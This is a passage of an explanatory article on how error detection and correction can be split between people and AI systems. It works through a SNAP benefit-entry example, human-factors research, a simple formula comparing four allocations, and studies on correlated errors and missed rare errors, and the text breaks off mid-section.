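# Dividing error detection and error correction between people and AI systems

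## The steps from error to repair and who can take them

Error detection and error correction are separate jobs when people work with AI systems. Detection means noticing that an item, such as an answer, an action or an entry in a record, is wrong, and correction means changing the item to make it right. One party can do both jobs, but often one notices the error and another repairs it, and each may be a person or a piece of software. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how to divide such jobs since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with pilots and autopilots in mind. Language models allow more ways to divide them, because one system can now fill in a record, check it and rewrite it.

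### From a wrong wage to a right one

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food, and the size of a household's benefit depends on its income. Suppose an applicant's pay stub shows gross monthly pay of $1,450, but the caseworker enters $1,045. The household now looks poorer than it is, so the agency is about to pay it too much.

The first step is detection, in which someone notices that something is off. The suspicion can be vague. A reviewer may only feel that the benefit looks high for a household with a full-time worker. The next step is localisation, which means finding the part that is wrong, here the wage and not the rent or the number of children. The third step is to explain the error. The caseworker may have jumbled the digits, or $1,045 may be the take-home pay from another line of the stub. The repair to this entry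 is the same either way, but a caseworker who reads the wrong line has probably done so in other files too. The fourth step is correction, which replaces $1,045 with $1,450. The last step is to check that the new figure matches the stub and that the agency's software has recalculated the benefit from it.

SNAP's auditors already record some of these things separately. Chohlas-Wood explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) that the program's quality control data list where in the case each error occurred and how it occurred. For a mistyped wage, the location would be "wages and salaries" and the cause would be data entry.

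The value of localisation depends on who has to search for the error. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of choosing what staff should double-check before a state pays SNAP benefits. In one, a statistical model ranks whole cases by their risk of containing an error, and reviewers look for the error themselves. In the other, a language model compares the documents with the entered data and flags a specific discrepancy. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer without a flag needs 10 minutes for each part of a case and has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the errors there. With a flag, the reviewer needs 5 minutes and fixes 80% of the real errors. Under the main assumptions, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores and AI flags. This ratio is an estimate of what good localisation would save, because nobody has yet measured a language model's performance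 at this task on real SNAP cases in the way the simulation requires. The result held under a wide range of other assumptions.

The idea that these are separate abilities is about fifty years old. Curry and Gai in 1976 split the response to a system failure into failure detection, failure identification and corrective action, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on people who monitor automated systems. A person can fail at any of the three, for instance because their mental picture of the system does not match the system. Gawron also describes an older experiment, in which Vreuls and colleagues (1968) staged autopilot failures during final approaches in a flight simulator. Pilots failed to detect 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 when it slowly drifted off. Even when pilots noticed a failure, they sometimes misidentified the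 axis that had failed, disengaged the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it was faulty.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk use "error management" to mean detecting, understanding and correcting automation errors. Understanding, in their sense, includes both localisation and explanation. They reviewed the factors that affect error management and grouped them into automation, person, task and "emergent" factors.

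Neither scheme makes checking the repair a separate step, and there is a good case for adding one. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that one scientist directed in running experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. The configuration allowed measurement points as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed this setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. This was a silent error, which produces no visible sign of failure such as an alarm or a failed test, and confirming the setting did not reveal it. The equivalent in the benefits office would be confirming that the wage field now shows $1,450 without checking the payment.

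An error can also be harder to detect than to correct, or the reverse. A wrong wage may take an hour to find and seconds to retype, while an overpayment may be obvious once it is made but take months to recover. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which offers a method for vetting AI product ideas before they are built, therefore plots ease of detection against the effort of mitigation.

### Four allocations

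An allocation specifies who detects an error and who corrects it. Either role can go to a person or an AI system, so there are four possible allocations, named here with the detector first.

The traditional arrangement is person-person. In the SNAP reviews, an experienced member of staff checks a case before the state pays and returns it to the original caseworker if something is wrong. In the AI-person arrangement, the AI detects the error and a person corrects it, as when a spell-checker underlines a word and leaves the writer to change it. Chohlas-Wood's proposed system is also AI-person, although a person does part of the detecting. The AI flags the wage (a flag is a detector's message that an item may be wrong), a reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag, and the caseworker corrects the entry only if the flag is confirmed.

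People use the person-AI allocation when they tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong and ask for a better one. A caseworker might do the same with a form that an AI system has drafted. The scientist who spotted the 0.05 mm grid is a more specialised example.

Form-filling software offers examples of AI-AI, the newest of the four. *CRAFT* (2026) presents a system that fills in spreadsheet forms, then inspects its draft and separates suspicious cells, which probably need repair, from reliable ones, which the repair must leave alone. Errors are hard to spot because many wrong entries, such as a value one cell away from where it belongs, look plausible by themselves. *CLAIRE* (2026) describes a workflow for healthcare paperwork with four AI roles, including an error corrector. The workflow may reformat data that the source record supports, but it may not invent facts or change a service code,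 and it blocks unresolved cases until staff have looked at them.

Real work mixes the four. Luthra and colleagues used the complete message logs of their three experiments to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error. At least two participants had a part in 59–68% of the corrections, depending on the experiment. A single participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13%. In 32–41% of the corrections, the error was a mistaken statement that needed only a clarification, with no change to the code or settings. A language model did most of the tracing, but the 59–68% share barely changed when the researchers counted only corrections whose tracing had been confirmed by two models from another company. The larger limitation is that all three experiments had the same scientist, instrument and agent platform.

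### Who made the error

Naming only the detector and the corrector leaves out whoever made the error, who may be either of them or neither.

Whoever made an error often knows something that nobody else does. The caseworker may remember the interview with the applicant, which is one reason for a reviewer to send the case back instead of retyping the wage. But a caseworker who believes that take-home pay is the right figure will look at $1,045 again and see nothing wrong. The same worry applies to an AI system that checks its own work. Self-checking still seems useful, based on the synchrotron logs. Of all the errors in those logs, the lead agent introduced 45–61% and caught 41–48%, including many of its own.

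The scientist and the agents also made different errors, and different parties caught them. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught these from files and calculations. The scientist often caught agents' errors that took scientific judgement or a look at the plots to notice. The logs of three experiments contain only one repair made by the scientist.

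Who made the error also matters because some errors leave no evidence in the file. If the caseworker mistypes a wage, the pay stub contradicts the entry, but if the applicant never mentions a second job, all the documents agree and the benefit is still wrong. Chohlas-Wood therefore assumed that the AI system could detect the first error but not the second, however good the model.

Sometimes the party that appears to have made the error only passed it on. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports audits of a system that fills in forms from telephone calls. Among calls with at least one form error, 60% of the errors came from speech recognition or the surrounding software, and 40% from the form-filling model. When speech recognition caused the error, changing the field corrects the record, but the next call will go through the same faulty speech recognition.

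### Two older sources of the idea

Engineers call the question of which jobs to give to people and which to machines "function allocation". *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a plan for research on air traffic control, is the best-known document on the subject. It lists what people did better than the machines of the day (detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage, induction and judgement) and what machines did better (speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing many things at once).

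"Detection" on the list meant sensing small amounts of light or sound, as the version in Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, shows, so the list does not recommend that people detect errors and machines correct them. Fitts and colleagues urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these break down, and they wanted engineers to consider machines that monitor people. Lisanne Bainbridge later developed the worry about human monitoring in her "ironies of automation".

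Later writers found the list too general to use in design. Inagaki cites complaints that it contains no numbers, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan's objection that using it requires data about the particular context, most of which do not exist. A person's advantage may also disappear after some hours on shift, so it matters when each party does a job as well as which job it does.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single choice between person and machine with a choice at each of four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In the wage example, software could fetch the pay stub and the entered figure, compare them, choose the replacement and write it into the record. Detection, localisation and explanation belong roughly to the first two stages,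 and correction to the last two. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and an AI-person allocation has much automation in the early stages and little in the later ones.

Inagaki describes a case in which a machine detected the danger and people began the right correction but did not finish it. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. In Inagaki's view, a mechanism that finished the correction for them could have prevented the crash.

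The other source is conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Each can be either the speaker of the troublesome words ("self") or somebody else ("other"), and the recordings contain all four combinations. A speaker may stop and replace their own words, search for a name that a listener then supplies, or change a word after a listener queries it. Rarely, a listener both spots the trouble and corrects it.

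Listeners mostly left the repair to the speaker, even when they clearly knew the correction. In one recording, a man says that he likes the waiter over there, his friend repeats "waiter" as a question, and the man changes it to "waitress" and apologises. Listeners' queries also differ in how precisely they locate the problem. "Huh?" signals only that something went wrong, "who?" narrows the problem to a person, and repeating a word identifies that word as the problem. Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners prefer the more precise queries.

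Unlike the engineering schemes, this scheme includes the maker of the error. It does not show that makers repair best, because Schegloff and colleagues were explaining how talk is organised, not measuring accuracy. They also noted that correction by others seems more common when one party is still learning, as between parents and children.

### Five rates

Comparing allocations requires knowing how often each step succeeds. A simple formula uses five rates to calculate the share of items still wrong at the end. The example in the table uses invented counts for 1,000 wage entries, but its hit rate and correction success rate match Chohlas-Wood's assumptions.

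| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | Share of items that are wrong before anyone checks them | 100 of 1,000 wages are wrong: 10% |
| Hit rate (*h*) | Share of wrong items that the detector flags | The detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong wages: 80% |
| False alarm rate (*f*) | Share of right items that the detector flags | The detector flags 20 of the 900 right wages: about 2.2% |
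| Correction success (*c*) | Share of rightly flagged items that the corrector puts right | The corrector puts right 64 of the 80: 80% |
| Damage rate (*d*) | Share of wrongly flagged items that the corrector turns from right to wrong | The corrector spoils 1 of the 20: 5% |

The base rate depends on what one counts as an item. In the telephone audits of *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, the share of form fields that reviewers had to correct rose from 0.117% in one period to 0.17% in another, while the share of calls with at least one corrected field fell from 0.58% to 0.44%.

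The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. In the example, 20 of 100 flags (20%) are false, but the detector has wrongly flagged only about 2.2% of the correct wages. Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real, and the false alarm rate follows from that assumption, the base rate and the hit rate.

Hit rates also vary with the size of the error. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A single hit rate for wage errors would likewise hide the difference between a missing zero and two swapped digits.

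Correction success can depend on more than one person. In Chohlas-Wood's design, the reviewer has to confirm the flag and the caseworker has to make a new entry, so a low value could mean that reviewers were too sceptical or that caseworkers typed carelessly. The design has reviewers dismiss false flags and leave the entry alone, which amounts to setting the damage rate at zero. This is reasonable when the pay stub is on the screen, but less safe when the corrector takes a flag as proof of an error and feels obliged to change something.

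## Calculating which allocation leaves the least harm

The five rates combine into a simple formula for the share of items still wrong after checking. No allocation is best in every case, because the result depends heavily on how many items were wrong at the start and on which detector is paired with which corrector.

### Errors left after one round of checking

Start with the wrong items, which make up a share *p* of the total. The detector flags a share *h* of them and the corrector puts right a share *c* of those, so checking repairs *phc* and leaves *p*(1 − *hc*) still wrong. The other items, a share 1 − *p*, were right to begin with. The detector flags a share *f* of them by mistake and the corrector spoils a share *d* of those, which adds (1 − *p*)*fd* new errors. The share of items still wrong is therefore:

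*p*(1 − *hc*) + (1 − *p*)*fd*

Of the 1,000 wage entries in the earlier table, 100 are wrong at the start. The corrector fixes 64 of these and introduces an error into one correct entry, so 37 are wrong at the end.

Checking helps at all only if it repairs more items than it spoils:

*phc* > (1 − *p*)*fd*

This condition is hardest to meet when errors are rare. Most items are then correct, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones, and acting on a false flag can spoil a correct item.

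The formula treats every item as either right or wrong. If the true wage is $1,450 and a corrector replaces the mistaken $1,045 with $1,540, the formula counts this as a failed correction, even though the benefit is now much closer to what it should be.

### Four allocations compared

All the numbers in the following example are invented. An office checks 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong (*p* = 0.05). A person and an AI system can each do either job, at these rates:

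| | Hit rate (*h*) | False alarm rate (*f*) | Correction success (*c*) | Damage rate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| AI | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The AI catches more errors than the person but also raises more false alarms. It fixes more of the wrong items but also changes many right ones. The person's hit rate of 50% is close to the 44% that experts reached on the planted errors in the EduPanel test.

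The next table splits the errors left at a base rate of 5% into old errors that nobody repaired and new ones that the corrector made. It also gives the totals for base rates of 1% and 30%.

| Allocation | Old errors left (5%) | New errors (5%) | Total at 5% | Total at 1% | Total at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-person | 30 | 0.95 | 30.95 | 6.99 | 180.7 |
| Person-AI | 27.5 | 5.7 | 33.2 | 11.44 | 169.2 |
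| AI-person | 14 | 4.75 | 18.75 | 7.75 | 87.5 |
| AI-AI | 9.5 | 28.5 | 38 | 31.6 | 78 |

At a 5% error rate, using AI for both detection and correction (AI-AI) fixes more of the original errors than any other allocation but leaves the most harm overall. The AI detector correctly flags 45 items and wrongly flags 95, and the AI corrector introduces errors into 28.5 of those 95. A human corrector given the same 140 flags introduces errors into fewer than five of the wrongly flagged items.

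At a base rate of 30%, AI-AI becomes the best of the four allocations. The abilities of the two parties have not changed, but the AI detector now sends 270 real flags and only 70 false ones. Compared with a human corrector, the AI corrector repairs 27 more of the 270 and spoils 17.5 more of the 70, so it leaves 9.5 fewer errors. AI-AI overtakes AI-person at a base rate of about 22%.

This crossing point exists because the AI corrector is 10 percentage points better than the person on real flags but 25 points worse on false ones. The AI is therefore the better choice when real flags outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1. The base rate matters only because it affects this ratio, which also depends on the detector. A person raises few false alarms, so when a person does the detecting, the AI becomes the better corrector at a base rate of only about 9%.

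When 1% of items are wrong, AI-AI turns 10 errors into almost 32. With these rates, it does more harm than good whenever fewer than about 3.6% of items are wrong. Person-person is the best allocation at 1%, because the AI detector sends even a careful corrector so many false flags that the resulting damage outweighs the extra repairs.

Evaluators often plant errors in the test material because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure performance, but this can lead them to choose the wrong allocation. An office that compared the four allocations on a test set with 30% errors would choose AI-AI, which would be the worst of the four if its real files contained 5% errors. The office can avoid this by measuring *h*, *f*, *c* and *d* on the test set and then putting the real base rate into the formula. This still assumes that the detector behaves the same when errors are rare, which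 is doubtful for people who have gone hours without seeing one.

### The cost of flags and of different errors

Counting errors ignores the work of checking. It also treats all errors as equally bad. Let *r* be the cost of having the detector read one item, *k* the cost of handling one flag, *M* the cost of an old error that remains and *S* the cost of a right item that the corrector spoils. The expected cost per item is then:

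*r* + *k*[*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*] + *Mp*(1 − *hc*) + *S*(1 − *p*)*fd*

The part in square brackets is the share of items that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose that a person in the invented office needs one minute to read an item and five minutes to deal with a flag, and that the AI's time counts as zero. At a base rate of 5%, person-person takes 1,220 minutes: 1,000 for reading and 220 for the 44 flags. AI-person takes 700 minutes, all spent on its 140 flags, and leaves fewer errors. AI-AI needs no staff time but leaves about 19 more errors than AI-person, so the office saves about 36 minutes for each extra error. That might be worthwhile for a misspelt street name, but probably not for a wrong benefit payment.

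*M* and *S* can also differ. A spoiled item may be worse than an old error because the file now carries a note that someone has checked it, so nobody will look again. At a base rate of 30%, AI-AI no longer beats AI-person once a new error is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as an old one. If instead an old error is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a new one, AI-AI beats AI-person even at a base rate of 5%. This could happen in a search for dangerous drug combinations, where a missed combination may kill a patient and an unnecessary substitution usually does little harm.

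*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy where an alert signals to a control room operator that a milk container is empty. The operator either starts the cleaning process or inspects the container first. A needless inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. By these figures, an inspection pays only if the chance that milk remains is above about 13%. When the alert sounds and the operator also believes the container is empty, the chance is 0.003%. The alert is so reliable that the operator should start cleaning even when they suspect a false alarm. A company that keeps the operator as a safeguard is therefore paying for a check that should never change the decision, and the study's measure puts the operator's responsibility for the outcome at zero.

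The hit rate and false alarm rate also depend partly on choice, since most detectors can flag errors more or less readily. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person and an automated checker working together. It fixes the false alarm rate because, without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a detector could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between the two rates. In its standard version, a detector gives each item a noisy score for how suspicious it seems and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. The scores of right items and of wrong items each follow a bell curve, and the distance between the two curves is the detector's sensitivity. Raising the threshold lowers both rates but does not change the sensitivity. If the invented AI detector raised its threshold until it flagged only 2%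 of right items, as the person does, it would still catch about 69% of the wrong ones.

The stricter threshold helps if the corrector is careless, but a careful corrector does better with a detector that flags more freely. At a base rate of 5%, the stricter threshold reduces the errors left by AI-AI from 38 to about 24. It increases those left by AI-person from about 19 to 23, because the person was already dismissing most of the false flags and now sees fewer correct ones.

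A person who reviews flags should also adjust their own threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models a person who uses Bayes' law to update the probability of an error after seeing the machine's classification, then chooses the threshold with the best expected result given that probability. In the invented office, 5% of all items are wrong, but 32% of those the AI flags are wrong and only 0.6% of those it passes. A person should therefore accept much weaker evidence of an error in a flagged item than in an unflagged one. This can be hard, because the reviewer has to know roughly how accurate the machine is.

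### Choosing the detector

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed the best-known method for deciding whether a person or automation should detect failures, which is to compare the expected value of each choice. A designer needs the probability that each party will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

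In the notation used above, the comparison works as follows. Let *G* be what is gained when the detector catches a failure instead of missing it, and *W* what is lost when it raises a false alarm instead of staying silent. Automation is the better detector if:

*p*(*h*<sub>AI</sub> − *h*<sub>person</sub>)*G* > (1 − *p*)(*f*<sub>AI</sub> − *f*<sub>person</sub>)*W*

The left side is the value of automation's extra hits, and the right side is the harm from its extra false alarms. If one party has more hits and fewer false alarms, it is the better choice however large the benefits and harms are. Otherwise the choice depends on *p*, *G* and *W*.

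In the invented office at a base rate of 5%, the AI detector produces 20 more hits than the person and 76 more false alarms. It is the better detector if the benefit of a hit is more than 3.8 times the harm of a false alarm. With a human corrector, each hit removes an average of 0.8 errors and each false alarm creates 0.05, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the AI should do the detecting. With an AI corrector, each hit removes 0.9 errors and each false alarm creates 0.3, a ratio of only 3 to 1, so a person should do it. The table shows the same result, with AI-person beating person-person and person-AI beating AI-AI.

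The example shows a limit of the criterion. Sheridan and Parasuraman assumed that the costs and benefits are the same whether a person or automation does the task. That is reasonable when the response to an alarm is standard, such as shutting down a pump. When someone has to diagnose and repair the error, the value of a hit can depend on who made it. A person who notices a faulty entry while reading the file often already partly understands it, and can repair it faster than someone who is given only a flag.

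The criterion also requires knowing the probabilities, the same difficulty Sheridan raised about the older lists of what people and machines do best. It measures accuracy but not speed, although a slow correct response can be useless when an aircraft is close to the ground. The expected value is the same for one loss of $1 million and a thousand losses of $1,000, which an agency may see very differently. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value.

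### Food assistance as a test case

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation of SNAP payments applies this kind of reasoning to a real programme. The payment errors come from the programme's quality control records, but the rates of detection and correction are assumptions.

From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost of its SNAP benefits. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, excluding errors of $56 or less, as a percentage of benefits paid. These rules affect how much each error matters to a state. Underpaying a family by $100 counts the same as overpaying it by $100, and reducing the rate from 6.1% to 5.9% is worth far more to a state than reducing it from 5.9% to 5.7%.

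Chohlas-Wood compared risk-based review and AI-only review with a combination of the two. In combined review, staff first check the cases the AI flagged, starting with the riskiest, and then search the unflagged cases.

As before, the AI is assumed to flag 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, 80% of its flags are assumed to be real errors, and 80% of corrections are assumed to succeed. Handling a flag takes 5 minutes. An ordinary check of one category, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Staff time costs $40 an hour, of which the state pays $30 after federal reimbursement.

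In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) start at 6% or above. Combined review brings 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-only review 19. Combined review is cheaper than risk-based review in 22 of the 25 jurisdictions that both methods bring below 6%, and the sevenfold cost difference is the median for these 25.

AI-only review takes little staff time, but it can remove only some of the errors. It detects at most 80% of the visible errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those it detects, so it removes at most about 64% of visible errors however much staff time a state uses. It removes none of the errors that leave no trace in the file. AI-only review is enough for California to reach its target, and risk-based review needs about 10 times as much staff time to do the same. In Massachusetts, the error rate is still above 6% after reviewers check every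 AI flag. The District of Columbia has to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, and even combined review eliminates only 55%.

Much of the sevenfold difference follows directly from the assumed times and success rates. With 80% of flags real and 80% of real errors corrected, a reviewer spends about 7.8 minutes on flags for each error corrected. An ordinary check that takes 10 minutes and works half the time costs 20 minutes per success, even if every category checked contains an error. Most do not, so the real figure is higher. Chohlas-Wood therefore varied the assumptions one at a time:

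| Changed assumption | Cost of risk-based review relative to combined review (median) |
|---|---|
| None | about 7 times |
| A flag takes 2.5 minutes to check | 8.0 times |
| A flag takes 10 minutes to check | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary category check takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| An ordinary category check takes 20 minutes | 14.0 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 90% of the time | 2.5 times |
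| Risk scores are much more accurate | 4.0 to 4.7 times |
| Risk scores identify exactly which cases contain an error | 3.0 times |

Combined review is cheaper in every row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The last row shows that even if staff knew exactly which cases contained errors, searching for those errors would still cost three times as much as combined review.

The success of AI-only review depends more on which kinds of error the AI can detect than on how reliably it flags them. If the AI can detect only mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, AI-only review succeeds in 14 jurisdictions. If it can also detect information that applicants withheld or got wrong, which would require access to outside records, AI-only review succeeds in all 27. Raising the hit rate for detectable errors from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions where it succeeds only from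 17 to 21.

Combined review is less sensitive, succeeding in 24 to 27 jurisdictions in all these tests. Failed corrections reduce that number the most. It succeeds in 24 jurisdictions if reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors behind flags, and in 25 if the AI flags only 60% of detectable errors. The difference arises because staff never search a flagged case for anything else. An ordinary check may still find an error the AI misses, but a case gets no further attention after a reviewer mishandles its flag. An alternative procedure, in which staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, succeeds in all 27 jurisdictions, though it usually costs more.

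The sensitivity tests do not vary the share of flags that are real, which stays at 80%. This may be the assumption most likely to fail. If only 20% of flags were real, staff would have to check four times as many flags to find the same number of errors. That would take as long as spending 20 minutes on each flag at the original 80%, and the longest time tested was 10 minutes. Extra false flags would also remove more cases from the ordinary search, because a case with any flag gets only a flag check. Reviewers in the simulation never make a correct entry wrong, so false flags can waste their time but cannot create the new errors that made AI-AI the worst choice in the invented office.

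### When both parties miss the same errors

The comparison of four allocations assumed that each party's rates stay the same regardless of who it works with and who made the errors. This assumption often fails, for example when an AI system checks its own work. With the invented rates and a base rate of 5%, AI-person leaves less harm than person-person only if the AI's hit rate is above about 60%. An AI that catches 90% of people's errors but only half of its own would therefore be a better detector than a person for a caseworker's entries, but a worse one for its own.

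The correction rate, *c*, also depends on circumstances, because it covers only the items that a particular detector has correctly flagged. If a detector finds mainly obvious errors, which are also easy to repair, the corrector will look better than it would with a detector that finds subtler ones. A rate measured with one detector may therefore be misleading when the same corrector works with another.

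Correlation also reduces the benefit of a second detector. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often two parties err on the same item. If their error rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both err is:

*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√[*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)*e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)]

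The same formula works for misses. In the invented office, the person misses 50% of wrong items and the AI misses 10%. Suppose both read everything and an item is caught if either flags it. If their misses are independent, 5% of wrong items get past both, so the pair catches 95%. If the correlation is 0.3, 9.5% get past both, which is barely better than the AI's 10% alone. At a correlation of one third, the person misses every error the AI misses, so the pair catches no more than the AI would alone.

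The person also adds false alarms. If these are independent of the AI's, the pair flags 11.8% of correct items instead of 10%. With a human corrector and a base rate of 5%, 17.6 errors remain if the pair's misses are independent, slightly fewer than the 18.75 that remain when the AI detects alone. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, 19.4 errors remain, which is more than with the AI alone, even though the office has paid someone to read 1,000 items.

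Flagging every item that either party suspects is a crude way to combine their judgments, and they would do better if they could pool the strength of their evidence. According to the ResQu model, the highest sensitivity that two detectors can reach together is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. For the invented pair, this would allow a hit rate of about 89% with a false alarm rate of only 2%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reaches an equivalent result by adding the precision of three sources: baseline evidence, human skill applied over several inspection steps, and the automated checker. Both calculations describe a best case, in which the sources are independent and the parties share how strongly they suspect each item, not just whether they flagged it.

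Guo and colleagues prove that when the errors of a person and an AI system are correlated above a certain level, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels is more accurate than the better of the two. When errors are strongly correlated, the two disagree mostly on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence gives little indication of whom to believe.

They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, using image classification data. In the 2,153 pairs below the threshold, combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2% on average. In the 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

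The result is more useful as a warning than as a design formula. For two equally accurate parties, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy, but Guo and colleagues note that this is exact only when both are close to guessing. For two parties that are each right 80% of the time, their more general approximation gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach because the maximum is 1. A designer with reasonably good checkers therefore has to measure how well the combination performs. The proof also doesn't cover discussion in which the parties arrive at a new answer, or a reviewer who gets a flag and opens the pay stub, since that reviewer is consulting new evidence and not just weighing two opinions.

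Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study the same question without assuming anything about confidence. A person and an AI each give a judgement, and somebody then makes the final decision. If the final decision keeps any answer on which the two agree, only disagreements can make the team better or worse than its members. The team beats the AI if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the person in a disagreement, and it beats the person if the same is true when it sides with the AI. It beats both only if both conditions hold. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions human correction and algorithmic correction, although "correction" here means overruling a wrong judgement, not repairing an item.

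The theorem follows from counting, since each time the team sides with the person against the AI, its number of correct cases rises or falls by one relative to the AI's. Sometimes the team's final decision differs from an answer the person and the AI agreed on. The team still outperforms both of them if its gains from settling disagreements exceed any net loss from these departures.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the seven. In three of the seven, the team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In a study of colorectal lesions, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the team 80%. The largest gain was on spinal X-rays, where orthopaedists and the AI scored 79% and 78% alone and 88% together, but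 that study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than both the clinicians and the team. The counts Campagner and colleagues report suggest that these clinicians overruled the AI too readily, possibly because they had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. They kept their answer in 85–91% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 59–84% of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the knee MRI study, the final decision followed the radiologist over the AI 440 times, and the AI had been right in 238 of those cases. Campagner and colleagues call the team's lower accuracy a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but that doesn't fit how often the clinicians kept their correct answers. Making them more sceptical of the AI would probably have lowered the team's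 accuracy further, unless it also helped them tell the AI's errors from their own.

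## People finding errors in AI output

The person in the invented office caught half of the wrong items no matter how common errors were. Real checkers catch fewer errors when errors are rare or when they have other work to do. They can miss nearly all of them when the wrong output looks plausible and their checks can't expose the fault.

### Rare errors and divided attention

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray image of a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) recounts a mock baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

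How often people miss a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *How did I miss that?* (2017), people who searched for two kinds of target missed 23% of one kind when it made up half of all targets and 37.5% when it made up a fifth. If an AI system gets 5% of form entries wrong and makes twenty kinds of mistake, a reviewer would see each kind in only about one entry in 400.

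*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible reasons for the extra misses. People may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less often at things that resemble the rare target. Haste may also contribute. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their last response, which suggests that some people had pressed "nothing here" out of habit and noticed the mistake just afterwards.

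Adjusting test results for the real base rate is therefore not enough when the detector is a person. Suppose an office plants errors in half of its test items and finds that reviewers miss 10% of them. If the miss rate quadruples when only 1% of items contain errors, the same reviewers will miss 40% in real work, and the office will catch a third fewer errors than it planned for. The exact multiple may not hold for documents, since a suitcase search takes seconds and its target is visible, but document reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

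A checker with several jobs also has to decide where to look. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to detect any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for the others.

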